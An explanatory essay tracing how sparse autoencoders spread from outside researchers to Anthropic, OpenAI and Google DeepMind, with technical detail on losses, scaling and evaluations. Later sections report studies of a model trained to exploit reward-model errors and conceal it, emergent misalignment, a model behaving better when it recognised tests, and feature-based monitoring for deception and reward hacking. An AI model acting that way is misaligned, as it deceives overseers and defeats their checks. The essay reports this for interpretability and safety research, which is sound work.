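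Bricken also influenced Conjecture. Its researchers tried adding noise to their autoencoders because a 2022 paper by Bricken and others had indicated that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. This line of work appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2023, and Bricken lists Olshausen as a co-author. So Bricken was already studying sparse features in autoencoders when he read Conjecture's draft. The draft could still have shown him that a plain L1 penalty was enough, or persuaded him to press for the method at Anthropic, but neither he nor his colleagues have described it as the reason they used the method.

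His replication shows that Anthropic took the report seriously enough to check it, but a team with a similar project would do that anyway, so it is only weak evidence that the report changed Anthropic's work.

### What Anthropic took from the report

One borrowing is certain. In May 2023, Anthropic scored dictionaries with MMCS and credited Sharkey and his co-authors with introducing it. Hume had written that his team measured the difference between a true direction t and a learned direction d by subtracting one from the other. For directions of length 1, the two measures carry the same information:

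‖d − t‖² = 2 − 2 cos(d, t)

A cosine of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. MMCS had a scale that people could read easily, while Anthropic's older measure could also handle directions of different lengths. The change made results easier to compare across groups but did not alter what Anthropic could find out.

The notes reveal more about the choice of algorithm. Five months after Conjecture's report, Anthropic was concentrating on dictionary learning but had not settled on sparse autoencoders. Henighan and Chris Olah worried that classical dictionary learning would solve a subtly different problem from the one they cared about. This concern favoured what they called the "sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But they had found sparse autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than classical methods. They wanted a method that trained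 as reliably as the classical ones and found only features the model really used.

Anthropic's own experiment in the same notes used a classical algorithm. It addressed a question that Conjecture had also worked on, namely how many features a dictionary should have. The researchers found Conjecture's methods for answering it inconclusive and proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data:

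1. Write the activations as a table of strengths multiplied by a table of directions.
2. Sort the numbers in each table into 100 bins and estimate the probability p of each bin.
3. Charge −log₂ p bits for each number and add up the total.

If 99% of the strengths are zero, each zero takes about 0.014 bits to describe, while a value that occurs once in a thousand takes about 10. A larger dictionary means more numbers to describe, but it may also make the strengths sparser, so that each takes fewer bits on average. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, dictionaries of the true size gave the best trade-off between accuracy and total bits. They also had the highest MMCS, so Conjecture's score helped Anthropic check an alternative to Conjecture's methods.

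By October, Anthropic had chosen the sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues called their version "similar to Sharkey, et al." and wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". They added that Anthropic had been exploring it only as one of several approaches in parallel. They also wrote that outside researchers had "independently investigated" the method in response to the company's 2022 paper.

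Anthropic concedes with this wording that outsiders committed to the method first, but not that it got the method from them. Although a company has an interest in describing its work as independent, Hume's comment supports Anthropic's description, and he made it well before there were two competing papers.

The period from May to October matters more for the question of influence than December 2022. In those months the volunteers posted their first features from Pythia-70M and the automated scores, and Anthropic went from doubting that it could train sparse autoencoders reliably to building its main study on them. Its researchers followed the outside work closely. They suggested an explanation for a pattern Huben had reported in June, compared their features with those Riggs had found, and thanked Huben, Riggs, Cunningham and Ewart for comments on the paper. They also cited the volunteers'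 results as a reason to expect the method to work on larger models, though their own preliminary results suggested the same.

None of this shows that the volunteers' work was decisive. Bricken and colleagues justified the choice on technical grounds, including the worry about finding features the model does not really use. Henighan and Olah had raised that worry in May, before the volunteers posted any results. The outside results may have made the choice feel safer, but Anthropic had enough reason to make it without them.

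### What copying would have looked like

Three days after Anthropic's study appeared, Huben compared its methods with those of his own team. He had not asked Anthropic to check his account, so his remark that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead is first-hand evidence only about the volunteers. The technical comparison is more useful, especially with Conjecture's original design beside it:

| | Conjecture, 2022 | Volunteers, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 |
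|---|---|---|---|
| Main object of study | MLP layers | Residual stream | MLP layer |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Shared | Separate |
| Offset b | No | No | Yes |
| L1 penalty | Averaged over the dictionary | Summed | Summed |
| Dead units | Counted | Left alone | Restarted |
| Training activations | About 15 million | 10 million | 8 billion |

The volunteers certainly followed Conjecture, yet in the first two rows Anthropic's design is closer to Conjecture's than the volunteers' is, so resemblance is a poor test of influence. It may count for a little with the weights, because Anthropic and Conjecture both kept them separate, while Bricken and colleagues noted that researchers commonly share them in autoencoders of this kind. But Bricken and colleagues justified separate weights by what they saw in their own trained autoencoders.

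Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared sensible choices, because two groups are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Conjecture mistakenly divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. The volunteers inherited this error from Conjecture's recipe and later removed it. Anthropic's published loss does not contain the error, but this is only slight evidence that the company worked independently, because it could have corrected the error before publication.

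An outsider did change Anthropic's method in the case of the offset b, though he was not one of those who had proposed sparse autoencoders. Marius Hobbhahn, who later helped to launch Apollo Research, had noticed that some toy models shift their data to avoid the cut-off of the ReLU. Bricken and colleagues write that his observations led them to test sparse autoencoders on artificial data with a built-in offset. The autoencoders failed to show the best trade-off at the true dictionary size until the team subtracted a learned offset before encoding and added it back after decoding.

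Conjecture could not have supplied the items in the last two rows, the amount of data and the restarting of dead units. Anthropic's researchers considered both important to their success, and neither came from the 2022 report. Anyone who had followed the report exactly would have got the same unreadable results on a language model.

Huben's comparison also shows that the two 2023 teams extended the method in different directions. The volunteers used about one eight-hundredth as much training data as Anthropic but studied far larger models. Huben put the two Pythia models at 19 million and 300 million parameters and Anthropic's at about 200,000, not counting the tables that convert words to and from numbers. If either team had just been following the other, it would have had less reason to choose such a different experiment.

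### Sharkey's estimate

After both papers had appeared, Sharkey commented under the report that it had probably advanced the "Anthropic/superposition" research agenda by 0.1 to 4 "counterfactual months". He thought that without Conjecture's results, Anthropic and everyone else would probably have reached the same point that much later.

The range runs from a tenth of a month, or about three days, to four months. If the whole gain had gone to Anthropic's study, then without the Conjecture report the study would have come out between 7 October 2023 and early February 2024, instead of on 4 October. Even the upper figure implies that Anthropic would have reached the method on its own.

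Sharkey co-wrote the report and supervised the volunteers' paper, so he had no obvious reason to play down the work's effect. But he had not worked at Anthropic and could not know what its researchers would have done otherwise. His estimate is an informed guess, though it is telling that he linked the agenda to Anthropic when his own report had advanced it.

The report could have had a large effect on the volunteers even if their work added little to the field. Without it, they would have had no experiment to repeat and might have worked on something else. Without the volunteers, the field would still have had Anthropic's study, but it would have lacked the independent confirmation and the tests on larger models, and perhaps lost some time. If leading includes causing others to take something up sooner, as it does here, the outside researchers led Anthropic by a few months at most.

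### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind started

The other two laboratories both published after October 2023, so the question for them is whose work they built on. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites four works when it introduces the method: the volunteers' paper, two Anthropic papers from 2023 and 2024, and a 2016 work by Gabriel Goh, a co-author of the OpenAI paper.

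The earlier work a paper cites may not be what prompted it. The choice of baseline is more informative, because researchers have to build it and then try to beat it. Gao and colleagues took their baseline, including the offset, from Anthropic's 2023 study. They replaced the L1 penalty with Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse rule. Jeffrey Wu, one of the senior contributors, had reproduced some of Anthropic's toy-model experiments before they were published in 2022. Anthropic therefore influenced OpenAI's work directly in two ways, while Conjecture's influence, as far as these choices show, came through the work of others.

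Google DeepMind had closer contact with the outside work. Its interpretability team's first progress update, posted on 19 April 2024, links to the Conjecture report. Tom Lieberum, whose criticism had made Sharkey less confident in the artificial data, co-wrote the team's paper on gated sparse autoencoders that month. So at least one member of the team had studied the report long before Google DeepMind published on the method. But in the gated autoencoder paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used Anthropic's 2023 design as their baseline. Another co-author, Neel Nanda, had earlier replicated the main experiment in Anthropic's study.

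By 2024, Anthropic's version had become the standard one. One person who reviewed the Conjecture report on the forum mistook it for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, until Sharkey pointed out that the report had come first.

Outsiders also influenced the laboratories by joining them. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the volunteers' paper, joined Anthropic and co-wrote its next large study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). His move gave the company someone who had made the method work on multilayer models with little money. It cannot explain why Anthropic adopted the method, because the company had already done so before that study appeared.

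### Records that could decide the question

Anthropic probably has the evidence that would settle how much Conjecture influenced its work. The most useful evidence would be its code history, which should show when it first trained an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on a network's activations. If that was before Bricken received the draft of Conjecture's report, the report was not the source of the method. If it was later, the report may have influenced Anthropic, but Bricken's work with Olshausen could also have led to the same experiment.

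Bricken's comments on the draft would help interpret such a date. If he told the Conjecture researchers that he had already seen an autoencoder recover known features, their main result was not new to him. If the result surprised him as much as it did them, it probably changed what he expected to work.

Planning notes from May to October 2023 might show whether the team dropped classical dictionary learning because its own training runs had improved, because the volunteers had posted their scores, or for both reasons. Notes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could likewise show whether anyone there had proposed a project on sparse autoencoders before Anthropic's study came out.

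## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scaled and used the method

Outside researchers could show that sparse autoencoders worked on Pythia, but they couldn't test them on Claude or GPT-4, because only the companies that own those models can read their activations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested the method on their own models in 2024. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic kept the L1 penalty and scaled up almost everything else, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI and Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the penalty. A Google DeepMind team led by Tom Lieberum then released Gemma Scope, a large collection of dictionaries that anyone can use.

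| Work | Language model | Features per dictionary | Training data | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Text only | L1 penalty |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | 40 billion tokens | TopK |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 8 billion tokens | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and parts of 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens | JumpReLU |

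### Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and the team studied the exact version that customers were using. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training costs less, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The loss was

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

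The only change from 2023 is the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty. It replaces the earlier rule that every direction must have length 1.

The compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between more features and longer training. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders to find the best split at each budget, then extrapolated to larger budgets. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. With a hundred times the compute, the number of features should grow more than tenfold and the number of steps less than tenfold.

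This made the engineering predictable, but about 65% of the largest dictionary's 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest dictionary. That left about 12 million working features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

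The features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text.

In 2023 Anthropic had checked its Arabic feature against a program that recognises Arabic script. No such program exists for a topic like neuroscience, so the team had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the descriptions well, and weak ones less so. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to describe. In a fairer comparison, Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features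 and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82% of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so inspecting neurons would not have found the same features.

To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers fixed the feature's strength at a chosen value, as Anthropic had done with the Arabic feature. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

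The most carefully studied example is a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the researchers forced the feature on in correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they forced it strongly negative in faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. A feature that detected only odd spellings would not behave like this. Another feature fired on functions that perform addition, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers forced it on, Claude reported that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3.

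These experiments showed that the method could work on a commercial model, a question Anthropic's 2023 study had left open. They did not produce the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The missing features were for rare concepts. As a rule of thumb, a concept was likely to have its own feature only if it appeared at least about once per N tokens, where N is the number of working features. Covering concepts ten times rarer would therefore take about ten times as many working features. The team also had no rigorous way to measure how often a feature fails to fire on text that fits its description.

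### Replacing the L1 penalty

Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries still had the shrinkage problem shown in the earlier example, where a feature with a true strength of 2 came out at 1.5 when λ was 1. Within five months of Wright and Sharkey's February 2024 measurements, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had three ways to avoid it, none of which penalizes the strength that the decoder uses.

**TopK.** OpenAI's autoencoder uses Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse rule, which keeps only the K largest readings:

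f(x) = TopK(W(x − b))

Since this fixes the number of active features in advance, the loss needs no penalty and is just ‖x − x̂‖². In the example it becomes (2 − x)², which is lowest at the correct value, x = 2. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much meaning it carries.

**Gated units.** Google DeepMind's gated autoencoder, published in April 2024, separates two questions that a ReLU answers together: whether a feature is present, and how strongly. One encoder computes a gate gᵢ for each feature, and another computes a strength fᵢ, which counts only if the gate is above zero. The loss has three parts:

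L(x) = ‖x − b − D f‖² + λ Σ gᵢ + ‖x − b − D g‖²

The penalty applies only to the gates. Training could reduce the penalty by making every gate tiny, so the last part of the training objective requires the gates to reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gates don't distort the directions.

In the one-feature example, the loss is (2 − f)² + g + (2 − g)², which is lowest at f = 2 and g = 1.5. The gate still shrinks, but this doesn't affect the value passed to the decoder. A weak feature can still stay off, because if its true strength is 0.4, the best value for the gate is zero. To save computation, the two encoders share their weights apart from a scaling factor and thresholds for each feature.

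Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated units on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. For the same reconstruction accuracy, a gated autoencoder needed about half as many active features as one with an L1 penalty. In a blind comparison, people found the two autoencoders' features about equally easy to interpret, even though the gated one reconstructed better.

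**JumpReLU.** Google DeepMind's next version went back to a single encoder and gave each feature a learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A reading above the threshold passes through at full value. The penalty is λ times the *number* of active features, which is what researchers had wanted to penalize from the start. In the example, a strength of 2 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a total of 1. A strength of 1.5 gives a total of 1.25, and switching the feature off gives 4, so the correct value has the lowest total. In general, a feature of strength g is worth keeping when g² is greater than λ, and any feature that is kept stays at full strength.

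The count still has no useful gradient on any single token, but its average over many tokens changes smoothly as the threshold moves. The rate of change depends on how many readings lie close to the threshold, which one can estimate from a batch. Suppose 1% of a feature's readings fall in a window of width 0.1 around its threshold. The density there is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would switch the feature off on about 0.1% of tokens. Training uses these estimates in place of the missing gradient.

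On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders were at least as accurate as gated and TopK ones with the same number of active features, and their features were similarly interpretable. But more of their features fired on over a tenth of all tokens, and such features tend to be hard to explain.

All three designs still compute the feature strengths in a single step. They therefore make the same error as in the example with three directions in a plane, where two overlapping features were both present and each came out at half its proper strength.

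### OpenAI's scaling laws

Gao and colleagues worked out how a sparse autoencoder's error depends on its size, using GPT-2 small and models related to GPT-4. Developers use similar rules to predict a language model's performance before they train it. The group then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 itself.

They first had to deal with dead features, which in their experience could make up 90% of a large dictionary. They started each encoder as a copy of its decoder, so that every feature began by detecting its own direction. They also added a second, smaller loss. After the active features have done their work, an error e = x − x̂ remains, and the added loss asks the strongest of the dead features to rebuild it:

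L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead features' reconstruction and α is a small weight. Dead features are thus trained to represent whatever the dictionary is missing. Anthropic's 2023 restarts had the same aim but happened at four fixed points in training, whereas this signal acts throughout. Only 7% of the 16 million features were dead at the end.

With n features in the dictionary and k active at a time, the error followed a formula of this form:

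error ≈ A kᵃ n^−(b + c ln k) + B k^−d

The first term falls as the dictionary size n grows, and falls faster when k is larger. The second term does not depend on n, so if only 32 features may be active, some error remains however wide the dictionary is. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, which makes it harder to keep up with new models on a small budget.

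Gao and colleagues also used tests other than error, because a low error is not the purpose of the method. They checked how well the single best feature predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no questions about text. They measured how precisely a simple pattern could predict when a feature fires. They also removed features one at a time to see whether each affected a few of the model's predictions or many. Scores generally improved with the size of the dictionary, which supported the decision to scale. These tests went further than Anthropic's study, which had relied on the training loss to compare dictionaries.

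### What a reconstruction loses

Setting a model's activations to zero damages its performance, and Bricken and colleagues had tested how much of that damage their reconstructions avoided. By that measure, OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure. They took GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction inserted and estimated how much computing power would be enough to train a model to that loss. They could estimate this because a language model's loss falls predictably as its training uses more computing power. The answer was about 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

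Both figures can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18, the share recovered is (12 − 2.18)/(12 − 2), or 98.2%. But if the last tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by only 0.18, using the reconstruction cancels that entire gain.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought that few people outside the field understood this. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually reduces a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. He added that this estimate covers an autoencoder at only one layer, and that tracing how features interact requires autoencoders at several. Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, basically agreed and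 called the comparison with zeros "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also accepted the point, but said that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, and preferred to report the plain change in loss.

The missing 90% does not mean that the dictionary lacks 90% of the features. A model's last gains in training come from a great many rare facts and patterns that each lower the loss very little, and a dictionary is most likely to miss these. But an auditor may care most about rare patterns. The measure is a good reason not to treat a feature's absence from the dictionary as evidence that the model lacks it.

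### Gemma Scope

Anthropic and OpenAI did not release the dictionaries for their commercial models, because the dictionaries are of little use without the models' activations. OpenAI did release autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019. Google DeepMind then did the same on a much larger scale with Gemma Scope, for its newer Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope covers the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of 27B. The main release has over 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million features in total, though many overlap.

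For this effort, Google DeepMind used over a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. No group of volunteers could have paid for that. The team said it wanted to let outside researchers do work that would otherwise be possible only inside a laboratory, such as following a feature from layer to layer.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for the project. The release includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and dictionaries for the versions of the models trained for conversation. The first Gemma Scope had concentrated on models that only continue text. The conversational versions matter for safety because refusals,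 jailbreaks and misleading accounts of a model's own reasoning arise in conversation.

### Finding causes that nobody had specified

Elhage and colleagues had wanted a list of features because it might reveal things nobody had thought to look for. Two studies in 2025 tried using sparse autoencoders to find such things.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective and asked other people to find it. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, whatever the user wanted. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and its scores can contain systematic errors. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 such errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and trained a version of Claude on these documents.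 They then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, and it would not admit what it was doing.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped by letting investigators list the features active on an answer with an odd detail, such as chocolate in a savoury dish. Some of those features also fired on documents about errors in reward models, which connected the odd detail to its cause.

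The audit shows that the method can help find an unknown problem, but not that the teams needed it. The successful teams could also search the training data, and anyone who came across the documents on reward models had most of the answer. The problem was also unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers had trained it into the model with thousands of documents on one subject.

OpenAI's study dealt with a problem that nobody had planted. Researchers had discovered that if one trains GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a dictionary of about two million features to look for the cause:

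1. Train the dictionary on activations from the original GPT-4o.
2. Give the original and the retrained model the same prompts, and record the strength of every feature in both.
3. Rank the features by how much their average strength has risen.
4. Add or subtract the direction of each leading candidate, and count how many of the answers are malicious.

The feature with the clearest effect fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a retrained model reduced them. This suggests that training on bad code strengthens the model's representation of the bad characters who would write it, and that this representation then shapes its answers on every subject. The researchers also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid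 most of the damage, and they proposed monitoring the feature during training as an early warning.

This is the stronger of the two results. The researchers used the dictionary to narrow millions of candidates to one they could test, without having to guess that fictional villains were involved, and the test worked in both directions. However, this is still a research publication about an effect the researchers deliberately caused.

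### Checks before release

Anthropic has gone furthest in making the method part of its work on new models. The evidence is in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to describe the model's abilities and risks.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, marks the change. The model often said during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had grown stronger on test scenarios during training, and found several related to fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Part of its good record had therefore depended on recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers could not have learned by reading its answers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,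 a talk on how his Google DeepMind team had changed direction, Nanda put this work first among the case studies that had influenced him.

In early 2026, Anthropic said it had "experimented" with sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It used them with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

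With Claude Mythos Preview, that spring, the method moved from occasional investigation to monitoring. An online digest of the system card describes the set-up. According to its page *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the partly trained model. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The digest's *Section 4b* describes an automated pipeline that took features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested and distress, then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged some for attention. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.)

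Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features mattered to a particular action. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and y is the model's preference for the action, then removing the feature changes y by roughly

−fᵢ (∇y · dᵢ)

where ∇y is the gradient, a list of how sensitive y is to each number in the activation. For example, if the strength is 3 and one unit along the direction raises y by 0.2, the feature accounts for about 0.6 of y. One calculation gives the estimate for every feature at once, whereas the volunteers of 2023 had switched features off one at a time. The estimate is less reliable for large edits, so a researcher would still want to test the leading candidates by steering.

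Anthropic repeated the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7 and referred back to the Mythos Preview card for the approach. That is good evidence of routine use before release, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder did something a simpler tool could not. The pipeline looked for concepts that Anthropic had chosen in advance, and Anthropic could also have trained linear probes for these, which need labelled examples but no dictionary. The case for a dictionary is stronger when investigators do not know what they are looking for, as with Sonnet 4.5.

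### Standing at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind no longer treats the method as its main line of research. Its interpretability team had already decided in 2025 to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders when it posted *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December that year. The post described a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could measure progress directly. The company still released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of dictionaries, to outsiders that month.

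OpenAI's commitment to the method is harder to judge. Its clearest safety result with the method is the study of personas, but its best-known interpretability work since then takes another approach. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that people can follow the connections without a separate dictionary. This work revives the idea of building models that are readable from the start, which Anthropic had given up in 2023. OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata at Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without untangling them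 first.

Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders alongside other tools. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, developed in its fellowship programme. But newer tools do some of the same work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the sparse list of features with ordinary prose. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions need no labelling because they are already in words. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The paper lists Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing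 among its authors, which are also the names of OpenAI researchers who had reproduced Anthropic's toy models in 2022.

Other recent work at Anthropic avoids trained dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts out of a middle layer by estimating how changes there affect later layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Jasmine Shone, then an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic went back to plain neurons. Carefully chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

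Jack Lindsey explained the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's interpretability team had built its dictionaries to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, including recent cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, which makes the need for tools that read activations more urgent. Sparse autoencoders are one such tool, but under these priorities a more complete dictionary is no longer a goal in itself,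 and their value depends on how much they help an investigation compared with probes, lenses and written explanations.

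## Whether the method was worth adopting

The adoption of sparse autoencoders by three large laboratories does not prove that the method was worth adopting. Researchers follow fashions, and a tool that turns a model's activity into thousands of labelled features is easy to get excited about. If simpler tools do the same jobs equally well, the people who set this research agenda drew researchers and computing power away from better uses.

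The sceptics have a serious case. The method did worse than simpler ones on most tasks where researchers carefully compared them. Partly random dictionaries also scored nearly as high on the measures that had made dictionaries look good. Much of this evidence comes from people who had built sparse autoencoders themselves and hoped they would do better.

### Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper, the MIT doctoral student who had criticised the safety community's insularity, put his doubts in a form that others could check. On 5 May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, he gave probabilities for ten things the company's next paper on the method might do. The prediction-market page Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his list:

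| Prediction | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People read the activating text and judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers edit features picked because they look interpretable | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the dictionary beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its dictionary removes abilities that the dictionary's training data lacked | 20% | No |
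| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the training data contained | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs feature strengths | 10% | No |
| Editing arbitrary behaviours, not just convenient ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability that the paper would do it. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He praised the experiments but concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and he began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work served its image more than practical safety.

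The score is only weak evidence against the paper. It equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper's probabilities implied, 3.74. Even if his probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, a paper would typically land about one item above or below the expected number. Which predictions came true matters more. The paper did the first three things on the list, all of which earlier interpretability papers had already done. None of the three required the method to beat another technique, whereas most of the other seven did.

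Some readers replied that it was worth knowing whether the method scales to a commercial model, and that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. Manifold users bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025.

### Detecting harmful requests

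By then Google DeepMind's interpretability team had run the kind of comparison Casper wanted, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025. Nobody can check a dictionary against a model's true features, so they reasoned that a good dictionary should at least help with a task that people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from users, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

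The usual tool for this is a linear probe. It learns one weight for each number in the activation x and computes

score = w · x + c

A high score means "harmful". The team expected such a probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt but thought a sparse autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that can use every number in the activation may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, a probe restricted to a few dictionary features should be less likely to do so.

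To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless requests, for example by asking how many words the text contains. A probe that reacts only to alarming words would fail on these. They trained the probe on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in its training data.

The team measured success by the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single dictionary feature could not separate the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

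One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. The team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions of the activations. With the original dictionaries, using reconstructions instead of the real activations lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the real activations would misrank about one pair in a thousand, and a probe on the reconstructions about fifty. The reconstructions had lost information needed for the task.

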